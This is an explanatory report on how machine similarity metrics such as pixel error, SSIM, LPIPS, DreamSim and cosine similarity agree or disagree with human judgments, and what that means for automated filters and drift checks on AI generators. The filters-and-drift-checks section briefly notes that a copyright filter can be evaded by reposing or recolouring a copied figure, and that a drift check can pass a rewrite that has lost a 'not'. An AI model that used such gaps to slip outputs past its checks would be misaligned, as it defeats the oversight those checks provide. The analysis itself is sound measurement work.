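# Machine similarity metrics and human judgments of similarity: where they part, and what that means for automated checks on AI generators

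## How do people judge similarity, and how do machines compute it?

A similarity metric takes two items, such as two pictures or two sentences, and returns a number for how alike or how far apart they are. Developers use these numbers to check the output of generators, the AI systems that produce text, images, video and other content. One kind of check compares a generated picture with a protected drawing and blocks the picture if the two score as too close. Another compares a rewritten instruction with the original and blocks the rewrite if the two score as too far apart. Both checks are meant to enforce a rule about what people would call the same, but a metric's score does not always match people's judgment.

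In a strip of fine black and white stripes, four pixels in a row might have the brightness values 0, 1, 0, 1. Sliding the stripes along by one pixel changes the values to 1, 0, 1, 0, while blurring the strip heavily turns it flat grey, with every value at 0.5. Euclidean distance, one of the simplest image metrics, squares the difference at each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. It puts the shifted stripes at a distance of 2 from the original and the grey at a distance of 1. A person would almost certainly judge the shifted strip to be closer, since it still has stripes. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, cite blur as a well-known failure of this sort. Their paper opens with image patches on which Euclidean distance and two more elaborate formulas ranked one candidate as closer to a reference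 while people chose the other. LPIPS, the metric introduced in the paper, compares the internal activations of a neural network instead of raw pixels. Its rankings match people's more closely but still differ from them in some cases.

### What researchers ask people

Data on human similarity judgments depend on the question people are asked. The most direct method is to ask for a number. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) analyses 214,200 ratings in which people scored pairs of photographs of animals, fruits or vegetables from 0 (not similar at all) to 10 (very similar). But people use rating scales differently, so one person may give a 7 where another would give a 5. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of items, so a set of 100 pictures calls for something like 10,000 comparisons.

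People's judgments of similarity also depend on how the question is asked. Marjieh and colleagues asked 2,406 people a second question about the same photographs: if the animal on the left has a certain (fictitious) enzyme, how likely is the animal on the right to have it? The answers correlated fairly well with the similarity ratings for animals (0.71), but much less for vegetables (0.36).

In two-alternative forced choice, people pick the more similar of two options instead of rating similarity on a scale. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel image patch and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 answers, which took people about three seconds each. The method's weakness is that people can decide for themselves what to attend to. Someone who cares about colour and someone who cares about sharpness may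 both answer carefully and still disagree.

For that reason, the team also tested for just noticeable differences, the smallest changes people can detect. Each person saw one patch for a second, a blank for a quarter of a second, then a second patch for a second, and said whether the two patches were the same. This question has a correct answer, which leaves less room for taste. A pair that people often mistake for identical counts as similar. The researchers also included control pairs, some identical and some with heavy noise, to catch people who were not paying attention.

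A mistake of this kind is a confusion judgment. Psychologists have long recorded these mistakes in a confusion matrix, a table in which each cell gives the share of trials on which people took the row's item for the column's item. In a 1957 experiment by Ernst Rothkopf, 598 people heard ordered pairs of the 36 Morse code signals and said whether the two signals were the same. The percentages of wrong "same" answers form a table of similarities between the signals, even though no one was asked to judge similarity.

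In the odd-one-out task, people see three items and pick the one that fits least, which leaves the other two as the similar pair. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two images in this task as the probability that people leave them together, averaged across many different third images. Each choice depends heavily on the third item. In a close variant of the task, where people chose which of two materials was more like a reference, *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports that participants treated chrome as similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but as dissimilar when the alternative was tin. Averaging over many third items evens this out but requires many more judgments. A complete table for the 1,854 objects in the THINGS image collection would take 1.06 billion triplets, according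 to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. However, 1.46 million answers, about 0.14% of that number, were enough to fit a model that predicted new choices nearly as well as the disagreement among people allows.

### The noise ceiling

That limit, called the noise ceiling, is the best agreement with human answers that any model could be expected to reach, given how much people disagree. When two people answer the same question differently, no single answer matches both, so no model can score 100%.

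*Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* gives figures that make the arithmetic easy. The researchers had four answers to each of 1,218 triplets of wood samples, with two options per triplet. All four answers agreed on 569 triplets, three of the four agreed on 439, and the answers split evenly on 210. A model that always gave the commoner answer would match four answers in each triplet of the first group, three in the second and two in the third. That comes to 4,013 of 4,872 answers, or 82%. The paper's own model reached 77% on its test set, which looks mediocre beside 100% and respectable beside 82%. (The comparison is rough, since the test set need not consist of these triplets.)

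Other estimates of the ceiling use agreement between people. Two randomly chosen people who answered the same wood triplet agree about 70% of the time. A model can exceed that figure, and this one apparently does, because the most common answer varies less than any one person's. So a report that a model "exceeds human agreement" may mean only that it predicts the majority answer well.

Ceilings based on only a few answers per question are also too high. If people answered every triplet by tossing a coin, no model could do better than 50% on new answers. But with four answers per triplet, the more common answer would match 69% of the recorded ones on average, because four tosses usually split unevenly.

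### Why human similarity is not a plain distance

The natural first model of these answers is a map. Multidimensional scaling, the usual way to draw one, starts from a table of pairwise similarities and moves points until similar items lie close together. In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard introduced a non-metric version, which assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows, not how fast. In 1987 he proposed the universal law of generalisation, under which similarity falls roughly exponentially with distance. In the simplest form, similarity equals e^(−d), where d is the distance, so it is 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at one, 0.14 at two and 0.05 at three.

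*Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) restates the argument behind the law, which concerns what someone can infer from a single experience. An animal eats a berry and finds it good. It assumes the berry belongs to a region of the map where all the berries are good, but it doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. Most of the possible regions that contain the first berry also contain berries close to it on the map, but few contain distant ones. Averaged over all the possible regions, the chance that a second berry is also good falls nearly exponentially with its distance from the first.

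Shepard's own evidence came from simple stimuli such as colours, shapes and speech sounds. Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on photographs, with 605,019 judgments in all. An exponential curve fitted well, with an average correlation of 0.96 between curve and data after correction for noise. The finding is the shape of the curve, because the scaling procedure itself places the points so that similarity falls with distance. This shape matters to anyone who reads a distance as a degree of difference, because equal increases in distance do not reduce similarity equally. Under e^(−d), moving an item from distance 0 to 0.5 lowers similarity by 39 points out of 100, while moving it from 3 to 3.5 lowers it by about two.

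The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that similarity was stable enough to map. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he shows that we can't measure how alike two things are by counting the properties they share if every class of things counts as a property, because every pair then shares the same number. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the pair itself and the whole trio. In a universe of n things, any two share 2^(n−2) properties. Counting only the important properties would help, but importance varies with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in, a bystander notices the shape and colour of the luggage, the pilot cares about its weight, and the passenger cares about whose it is and where it is going, so each would group the same bags differently.

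Goodman therefore considered "is similar to" little more than "a blank to be filled". Once somebody says that two bags are alike in weight, the word "similar" adds nothing. He made a related argument about psychologists' similarity scales. Such a scale holds under the conditions of the experiment, and he thought there was no neutral everyday judgment to check it against, so the experiment partly creates the measure.

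We can accept most of Goodman's criticism and still measure similarity. His counting argument assumes that every arbitrary class is a property, and nobody compares two pictures that way. If a context determines which properties matter and how much, it also determines how similar two things are. Some experimenters now tell people in what respect to compare things. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, people judged triplets drawn from 190 objects under one of several instructions: choose the two most alike in appearance, the two most alike in concept, or the two they would most likely find together. Because of Goodman's criticism, though, anyone who writes a rule about similarity should still say in what respect things are similar.

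Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, challenged the idea that similarity can be represented as distance between points on a map. Mathematical distance obeys three axioms. Every item is at distance zero from itself, and no two items are closer than that. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. The direct route from a to c is never longer than the route through b. Tversky argued that human similarity judgments fit none of these axioms well.

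Symmetry is the assumption that fits human judgments worst. When Tversky asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they would rather use, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. This could reflect English or Hebrew usage more than similarity, but ratings showed the same asymmetry. Across 21 pairs of countries, people rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. Errors in a test with briefly flashed block letters were also asymmetric. People wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials when the letter under comparison was contained in the standard letter, as F is in E, and on 12.4% when it contained the standard. Other researchers had attributed such asymmetries in naming tasks to a habit of favouring certain responses, so Tversky used a same-or-different question to rule out that explanation.

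His alternative, the contrast model, treats items as sets of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B holds the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights. When asked "how similar is a to b?", people attend more to a, so α is larger than β. For example, suppose each stroke of a letter counts as one feature, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. E has all three strokes of F plus one more, so the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2.

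Context can even reverse which of two things people judge more similar to a third. When one group was asked whether Sweden, Hungary or Poland was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Norway may have taken some answers that would otherwise have gone to Sweden, but Tversky reports that the effect persisted when people ranked all the options instead of picking one. Austria was an extreme case, and the average shift over 20 such sets was nine percentage points. Tversky did not refute the third axiom, but he offered an example against it. Jamaica is like Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was like Russia in 1977 because of its politics, but Jamaica is hardly like Russia.

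Robert Nosofsky's 1986 paper *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship* preserved much of the geometric model of similarity by giving each dimension a weight. The weights add up to one and change with the task. In a simple version, the distance between two items is the sum, over dimensions, of the weight times the difference on that dimension. Similarity then decays exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the weighted model shows why the question has no single answer. If items differ by either 0 or 1 on colour and on shape, a weight of 0.8 on colour and 0.2 on shape puts the red square at distance 0.2 from the red circle and the blue circle at 0.8. Swapping the weights makes the blue circle the closer match, even though the items' colours and shapes haven't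 changed.

Reweighting accounts for the Austria and Jamaica examples, since each comparison can bring out different dimensions. It doesn't account for asymmetry, because a weighted distance is still the same in both directions. A geometric model has to add something else for that, such as a separate term for how readily each item comes to mind. Tversky thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many settings. For automated checks, the context effect is probably more serious than asymmetry, because a standard metric applies one set of weights, fixed when it was built, whatever rule is being checked.

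### Embeddings, cosine similarity and thresholds

Most current metrics compute their maps with a neural network. The network turns each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can read as an arrow from the origin to a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. To compare two items, the software compares their arrows, most often by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

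The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow a. Dividing a · b by ‖a‖‖b‖ gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Cosine similarity can be illustrated in two dimensions. Let a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. With c = (−4, 3), the dot product with a is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0. With d = (6, 8), which points the same way as a and is twice as long, the cosine is exactly 1. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it loses any information the network encodes there.

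The raw dot product takes vector length into account, so it can score a vector as more similar to another vector than to itself. Here a · d is 50, while a · a is only 25. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* still uses the dot product to run the odd-one-out task on a network. It computes the dot products of the three possible pairs of embeddings, treats the pair with the highest value as the similar one, and counts how often the remaining image is the one people chose as the odd one out.

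Cosine similarity meets only some of Tversky's objections. Vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees give cosines of 0.71 for each neighboring pair and 0 for the outer pair, which matches his example in which Jamaica is similar to Cuba, and Cuba to Russia, but Jamaica is not similar to Russia. However, cos(a, b) always equals cos(b, a), and a pair's score stays the same regardless of which other items are being compared.

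Cosine values also depend on the space in which the items are placed. Tripling the first coordinate of every arrow in the example, which gives that dimension more weight, raises the cosine of a and b from 0.96 to 0.99 and lowers that of a and c from 0 to −0.79, even though the items have not changed. A cosine of 0.9 can therefore mean different degrees of similarity in different networks, and the formula does not tie it to a percentage of people who would answer "the same".

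Similarity scores are graded, but a check has to return yes or no, so its designer picks a threshold, the score at which the check switches from passing to blocking. With a threshold of 0.9, the pair a and b counts as alike and the pair a and c does not. A pair at 0.899 and a pair at 0.901 get opposite results, even if nobody could tell which was which.

### Filters, drift checks and the two kinds of error

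Two kinds of check use the same score in opposite directions. A similarity filter compares an output with a forbidden item, such as a copyrighted picture, and blocks it if the score is too high. A drift check compares an output with an approved item, such as the original wording of an instruction, and blocks it if the score is too low. A false pass occurs when a check lets through something that people would say breaks the rule, and a false block when it stops something that people would say keeps it. Which mistake is which depends on the kind of check:

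| Metric's verdict | People's verdict | Similarity filter | Drift check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Alike | Correct block | Correct pass |
| Alike | Different | False block | **False pass** |
| Different | Alike | **False pass** | False block |
| Different | Different | Correct pass | Correct block |

A metric that tends to miss differences people care about causes a similarity filter to block some legitimate pictures, which is a nuisance for users. In a drift check, it lets through an instruction that has lost the word "not". A metric that reacts strongly to differences people ignore causes the opposite errors. It makes a drift check safe but irritating, because the check flags harmless changes, and it makes a filter easy to evade, because a copied figure in a new pose or palette may score as unrelated. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, since raising it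 makes a filter more lenient and a drift check stricter.

An overall rate of agreement with people can hide these disagreements. If ten of every thousand outputs are copies that people would recognise, a filter that blocks nothing still agrees with people 99% of the time. The useful figures are the numbers of false passes and false blocks, counted separately on the kind of material the check will be used on.

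AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, faces a measurement problem when a rule is written in terms of human judgment ("not too similar to this character", "means the same as the approved text") but a machine enforces it using a score. Psychologists call the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is meant to capture its construct validity. For a similarity check, this depends both on how well the score matches the human answers researchers used to test it and on how well those answers reflect the judgment in the rule. The second gets less attention. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used small patches to keep the meaning of the picture from influencing people's choices. Participants were not asked whether two drawings show the same character, so a metric could match their answers up to the noise ceiling and still leave that question open.

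## How do image similarity metrics work, and how often do they agree with people?

The simplest image metrics, like the Euclidean distance in the previous section, compare two pictures pixel by pixel. Engineers usually report the average of the squared differences, called the mean squared error (MSE). They often convert it to decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), and a higher PSNR means a closer match. For brightness values from 0 to 1, PSNR is −10 log₁₀(MSE), so if every pixel is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 decibels. In both metrics, a change of a given size counts the same whether it falls on a face or on a patch of grass.

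People weigh changes differently. TID2013, a standard test collection, holds 3,000 distorted versions of 25 pictures, along with people's ratings of their quality. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, compare two versions of one picture, one damaged by heavy JPEG compression and the other by colour noise. Their PSNRs are almost the same, at 21.6 and 21.3 decibels, but people gave the compressed version an average rating of 1.66 and the noisy one 4.47, where higher is better. Across all pairs in the collection with equal PSNR, PSNR picked the version people preferred 51.1% of the time. Choosing pairs with equal PSNR more or less guarantees a result near 50%. But the paper's own metric picked the preferred version in 79.9% of the same pairs, so the versions differed in ways that people noticed and software could detect.

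The structural similarity index (SSIM), which dates from 2004, compares small windows instead of single pixels. In each window it compares the average brightness, the contrast, and the structure, meaning whether the two pictures get lighter and darker in the same places. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for a window is

SSIM(x, y) = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

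where μ is the average, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows. Identical windows score 1.

SSIM also gets the striped strip from the previous section wrong. The values 0, 1, 0, 1 have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Shifting the stripes by one pixel changes neither figure, but the covariance between the original and shifted strips is −0.25, so the shifted strip scores −1, the lowest possible value. The strip blurred to flat grey has a covariance of 0 with the original and scores about 0, so SSIM, like pixel error, ranks the grey as the closer match. Fine stripes are an extreme case, because a one-pixel shift exactly reverses them. But Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM was not designed for shifts and warps, and they also found that it penalizes blur too little. Pairs of patches that SSIM scored as close and a neural network scored as far apart generally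 contained some blur.

### How LPIPS works

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two pictures using a network that researchers trained for another purpose. One common version uses AlexNet, an early network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. The software runs both pictures through the network and records the output of five layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, one for each channel. A channel records how strongly one learned pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, appears at each position in the picture. The values of all the channels at one position form a list of numbers that describes the picture there, with 64 numbers in the first layer and 256 in the last.

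The software scales each list to length 1, so that only the mix of patterns counts and not their overall strength. It subtracts one picture's list from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, squares the results and adds them up. Then it averages these sums over all the positions in the layer, and adds up the averages from the five layers. In symbols,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗₚ − y⁰ₗₚ)‖²

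where l runs over layers and p over the Nₗ positions in a layer, yₗₚ and y⁰ₗₚ are the two scaled lists, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, and the scaled lists at one position are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). These are the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) from the earlier cosine example, shrunk to length 1. The differences are −0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying them by weights of 1 and 0.5 gives −0.2 and 0.1, and the squares of these add up to 0.05. If both weights were 1, the result would be 0.08, which is twice the gap between 1 and the arrows' cosine of 0.96. Without its learned weights, LPIPS amounts to a cosine comparison repeated at every position in every layer.

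LPIPS averages differences across positions, so a small local change can add very little to the score, even if it is the first thing a person would notice. If the layer in the example has 100 positions and the pictures match at the other 99, the layer's contribution drops from 0.05 to 0.0005. LPIPS also compares the pictures position by position, so it works best when they line up.

### BAPPS and the human score

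The channel weights are learned from people's answers in BAPPS, the Zhang team's collection of forced-choice and just-noticeable-difference judgments. For each training question, a small extra network receives the LPIPS distances from the reference patch to the two distorted ones and predicts which one people chose. Training adjusts the 1,152 channel weights to improve these predictions, without changing AlexNet itself. About half of the weights become zero, including 80% of those in the first layer but only 28% of those in the last.

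Some of the distortions in BAPPS are standard operations such as noise, blur, warping and compression. Others come from 96 neural networks that the team built to imitate the flaws of image-processing software. The test questions also include the output of real software that enlarges pictures, removes blur, adds colour or fills in missing video frames. Five people answered each forced-choice test question, and a metric's score is based on the share of them whose answer matched its own. Metrics that scored well on one of the two tasks tended to score well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93 between the scores.

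In the original results, pixel error scored 63.2%, SSIM 63.1% and LPIPS 69.8%, where guessing would score 50%. AlexNet without LPIPS's learned weights already reached 68.9%, so most of the improvement came from AlexNet's existing features. A network with random weights scored only 64.3%, so the training mattered and not just the architecture. LPIPS had its biggest lead over pixel error on the standard distortions, at 73.9% to 59.9%. On the output of real software, which is closer to what a check on a generator would process, the scores were 65.3% and 60.3%.

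The human score on the same test was only 73.9%, because people often disagree with one another. If a share p of people choose the first patch, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When people split four to one, two people agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68), while a metric that picks the majority's choice scores 80%.

Even 73.9% overstates how often people agree, because the formula partly compares each person with themselves. If five people split four to one, for example, the formula gives 68% agreement, but only six of their ten pairs agree, which is 60%. Correcting for this across the whole test lowers agreement between two different people to about 67%. By that measure, LPIPS predicts a person's answer slightly better than another person's answer does, though it still falls well short of the noise ceiling. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual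 Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) puts that ceiling at 79.7% for BAPPS, which is probably too high because it is based on only five answers per question.

Scores on BAPPS have hardly moved since 2018. Eimon and Kalva reran about 20 metrics for *PSIM*, a 2026 conference paper, and obtained 62.9% for PSNR, 64.1% for SSIM and 69.2% for LPIPS. Their own metric scored highest, at 70.4%. Scores reported under the same metric name also vary between papers. Zhao and colleagues give LPIPS only 66.2%, and their scores for each type of distortion match those that *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (Seidler, Campbell and Simpson, 2025) reports for a version of LPIPS built on VGG, a larger network than AlexNet. The AlexNet version scores about two points higher in the SUSS paper's table. Many new metrics beat LPIPS by less than that, so a developer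 who copies a threshold from a paper needs to know which version of LPIPS the paper used.

Zhang and colleagues found that retraining all of AlexNet on human answers raised its agreement with people from 76.8% to 80.6% on the kinds of distortion in the training data, but lowered it from 65.0% to 64.3% on the output of real software. Learning only the channel weights raised agreement on both, to 78.7% and 65.3%. Fitting a metric more closely to one set of human answers can therefore make it agree less with people on the images it is used on.

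### From ranking to thresholds

Forced-choice tests compare two versions of the same reference, so they don't show whether a metric's scores are comparable across references. An automated check needs them to be, because it applies one threshold to every reference and every kind of change. A metric could rank every pair correctly and still give a score of 0.3 to both a barely visible change in one picture and an obvious change in another.

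Seidler and colleagues tested something close to this. They took distortions of similar perceived severity from KADID-10k, a collection of 81 photographs damaged in 25 ways, and compared the scores that each metric gave to different kinds of damage. A metric that followed only perceived severity would produce the same distribution of scores for noise, blur and changes in brightness. They measured the departure from this as a KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For LPIPS, the divergence was 0.07 for noise and 0.23 for brightness, while for PSNR it ranged from 0.32 to 0.75. LPIPS was more consistent than PSNR, but a single LPIPS threshold would still treat some kinds of change more strictly than others.

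Agreement with people also depends on image resolution. When Saini and colleagues rescored TID2013 at 512 pixels instead of 256, the rank correlation between human ratings and LPIPS (the VGG version) fell from 0.76 to 0.66. The correlation for DISTS, a metric that compares statistics of a network's features, fell from 0.82 to 0.72. They attribute the drop to fitting metrics to human judgments, which ties the metrics to the kind of pictures people saw.

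Their own metric, JLD, avoids most of that fitting, though the researchers did use human data to choose among 245 configurations. It takes features from an early layer of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, and works out which changes in those features most affect the network's final output. It keeps the 64 most influential directions out of 384. In the example of the two damaged pictures, colour noise changed the early features a lot, but only 6.4% of the change lay in the directions that JLD keeps, against 14.3% for JPEG compression. JLD therefore scored the compressed picture as four times further from the original than the noisy one, in line with people's ratings. Doubling the resolution lowered the correlation of the metric's main part only slightly, from 0.850 to 0.845. Like LPIPS, JLD compares aligned pictures, and its main tests cover damage to a picture rather than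 changes in what it shows.

### DreamSim and the NIGHTS triplets

Two photographs of the same dog, one with its head turned, may differ at almost every pixel, yet people would call them very similar. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue in *DreamSim* that LPIPS and similar metrics compare colours and textures but miss similarities in layout, pose and content. To measure the problem, they needed pictures that differed in those ways.

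The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets of pictures. Each triplet came from one short prompt that named only a category, so its pictures showed the same kind of thing but varied in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or number of objects. People chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third, the reference. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds, dropping a triplet as soon as two people disagreed about it. The resulting collection, called NIGHTS, contains 20,019 triplets, each with at least six unanimous votes.

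NIGHTS excludes every triplet on which people were known to disagree, so its human ceiling is 100% by construction. This selection removed about four-fifths of the original questions. A score of 90% on NIGHTS therefore means that a metric gets nine out of ten clear cases right. It isn't comparable to a score of 70% on BAPPS, where many questions have no clear answer. A filter that uses such a metric will probably agree with people less often on borderline pictures, where people themselves disagree.

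DreamSim joins each picture's embeddings from three existing networks end to end, then takes the cosine distance between two pictures' combined embeddings. Two of the networks, CLIP and its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP, were trained to match pictures with captions. The third, DINO, was trained on pictures without captions or labels. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on the NIGHTS answers using LoRA, which trains a small number of extra parameters, here about 0.67% of each model's size. Training applies a penalty unless the picture people rejected is at least 0.05 further from the reference than the one they chose. If the chosen picture is at distance 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.32, the gap is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.03.

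On test triplets not used in training, DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for LPIPS, 83.1% for the best version of CLIP and 90.1% for the best version of DINO. DreamSim's three networks combined reached 90.8% before they were trained on human answers, so that training added about five percentage points.

DISTS did surprisingly well, at 86.0%, even though it is patch-based like LPIPS and was not trained on captions. One likely reason is that it compares overall feature statistics, so it depends less on the pictures lining up. If that is right, some of LPIPS's errors on NIGHTS come from how it compares features rather than from a lack of high-level features.

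Fu and colleagues also tested which properties of a picture DreamSim depends on by changing one property of a triplet at a time and checking whether the metric still made the same choice. Mirroring the reference picture had the least effect. Removing colour, shading or structure had more, and replacing the main object with noise had more effect than replacing the background. On ordinary photographs, DreamSim's choices followed the objects in the picture more closely than LPIPS's did, and followed colour more closely than those of CLIP-style networks. The tests covered only the metric, and people may depend on other properties. The results suggest that a similarity filter based on DreamSim should still catch a mirrored copy, but that a drift check may pass a picture with left and right swapped even when the instructions fixed the positions.

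### One metric for every kind of similarity?

Zhao and colleagues ran the main metrics on both collections, so the metrics can be compared under the same conditions. The figures are percentages of agreement with people.

| Metric | BAPPS (distorted patches) | NIGHTS (varied pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| SSIM | 64.1 | 62.1 |
| LPIPS (VGG version) | 66.2 | 74.5 |
| CLIP | 62.4 | 83.7 |
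| OpenCLIP | 65.3 | 84.8 |
| DINOv3 | 64.0 | 85.1 |
| DISTS | 67.8 | 86.0 |
| DreamSim | 68.3 | 95.7 |
| Estimated ceiling | 79.7 | 100 |

CLIP does slightly worse than plain pixel error at judging distorted patches, but beats it by 27 points on pictures that vary in pose and content. DreamSim leads this table in both columns, but Fu and colleagues found that training on NIGHTS lowered its agreement with people's odd-one-out answers in the THINGS collection. People go by appearance when they compare pictures of the same category, as in NIGHTS, but in THINGS they compare different kinds of object, such as a giraffe, a kitten and a beach, and go by what the things are.

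Results from Zhao's own model may help explain why one set of features doesn't serve both collections. The model uses CORnet-S, a network whose four stages correspond roughly to successive areas of the primate visual system. On BAPPS, features from the second stage worked best (68.9%), and those from the last stage, which corresponds to an area involved in recognising objects, did slightly worse (67.7%). On NIGHTS, the last stage did far better than the first (85.3% against 74.7%). Three to six dimensions were enough to get nearly all of the available accuracy on BAPPS, while the last-stage model needed 96 on NIGHTS. A model fitted to BAPPS carried over well to another collection of distorted pictures but poorly to NIGHTS.

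Both collections also leave out much of what generators are used for. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) reports results on pictures from software for editing, compositing, changing the viewpoint and building 3D models. LPIPS agreed with people 69.5% of the time, DreamSim 72.9% and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 77.9%. DreamSim led LPIPS by only about three points, compared with 25 in the original NIGHTS results.

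### Do better networks make better metrics?

LPIPS and DreamSim use features from existing networks, so they might improve automatically as those networks improve. Zhang and colleagues took this view in 2018, concluding that "a good feature is a good feature". Among the networks they tried, those better at classifying objects also tended to agree better with people about patches (a correlation of 0.64).

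*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) tested 722 networks on BAPPS. Each network was trained to classify ImageNet pictures, without any human similarity judgments. Agreement with people rose with accuracy among weak classifiers, then fell as accuracy rose further, with a correlation of −0.84 beyond the peak. ResNet-18, a fairly small network, classified 52.0% of pictures correctly and scored 68.5% on BAPPS, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly and scored 67.2%. A network with only six layers scored 69.1%, and AlexNet, the oldest of the group, still beat all the modern networks in their standard form.

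Training time had a similar effect. Agreement with people peaked within the first few passes through the training pictures, then fell while classification kept improving. Stopping training early raised the score of ResNet-200, a very deep network, from 67.6% to 69.5%. The best score, 70.2%, came from a shallow network whose training stopped early and whose features were averaged across each picture before comparison, instead of compared position by position. That score matched the best LPIPS variant from 2018, which had learned directly from human answers.

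These small differences matter because the whole range is narrow. Only about six points separate a network with random weights from the best result, so a loss of two points erases about a third of the most that training can add.

Kumar and colleagues did not find the cause of this reversal. They tested whether good classifiers learn to ignore whatever doesn't affect the category. For example, a network that classifies a blurred cat correctly may respond only slightly to the blur. They measured how much further a network placed the patch that everyone called more different than the patch that everyone called closer. This gap stayed fairly constant during training, even while agreement with people fell, and networks with larger gaps did not agree better with people. They also tried changing the formula for comparing features, using only the best layer, reducing the number of categories and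 removing fine detail from the pictures, but none of these explained the reversal.

The finding concerns distorted patches 64 pixels wide and only partly applies to whole pictures. On NIGHTS, large modern networks beat LPIPS easily, but bigger was not reliably better in Fu's tests. The largest OpenCLIP model scored 85.9% and a smaller one 87.6%, while scores for MAE, another family of networks, rose with size. Someone choosing a network for a similarity check can't rely on its size or its accuracy on other tasks, and has to test it against human answers on the relevant kind of picture.

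Another possibility is that the training goal matters more than how well a network achieves it. A discriminative network learns to label pictures, while a generative one learns what pictures look like in general. Comparisons between the two usually involve networks that also differ in design, size and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* by using a single design that can learn both ways at once. They trained 11 versions that differed only in the mix of the two goals, from 0 for pure labelling to 1 for pure modelling of pictures.

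An intermediate mixture of labelling and generation came closest to human behaviour on all six comparisons with people. On BAPPS, the best mixture was 0.6. It scored highest of all the networks tested on the forced-choice task and came close to the best labelling network on just noticeable differences (57.5% against 58.4%). In a test of how glossy surfaces look, with networks of the same design, pure labelling predicted people's judgments better than pure generation, and a mixture did better than either. This reversed other researchers' earlier finding that a generative network did better than a labelling network.

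This fits Kumar's finding that training for labels alone eventually makes a network less like people, though neither result identifies the mechanism. Developers also can't copy a single setting from it, because the best mixture ranged from about 0.3, for looking at the same parts of a picture as people do, to 0.8, for matching how people's answers spread over ambiguous pictures. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that tasks about categories need more labelling and tasks about the picture itself need more modelling, but they proposed this after seeing the results and haven't tested it yet.

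## Do text embeddings measure meaning or wording?

Text metrics, much like image metrics, first compared surface details and later compared features learned by a network. The oldest ones compare words or letters. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's words and sequences of up to four words also occur in a reference text, and penalizes texts that are too short.

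Neither score takes meaning into account. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of two headlines, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", whose similarity people rated at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning the first into the second takes three word edits, and the second shares five of its eight words and one of its seven adjacent word pairs with the first. Adding "not" to the first takes one edit, and the result shares seven of its eight words and five of its seven word pairs with the original. By both scores, the negated headline is therefore closer to the original than the paraphrase is.

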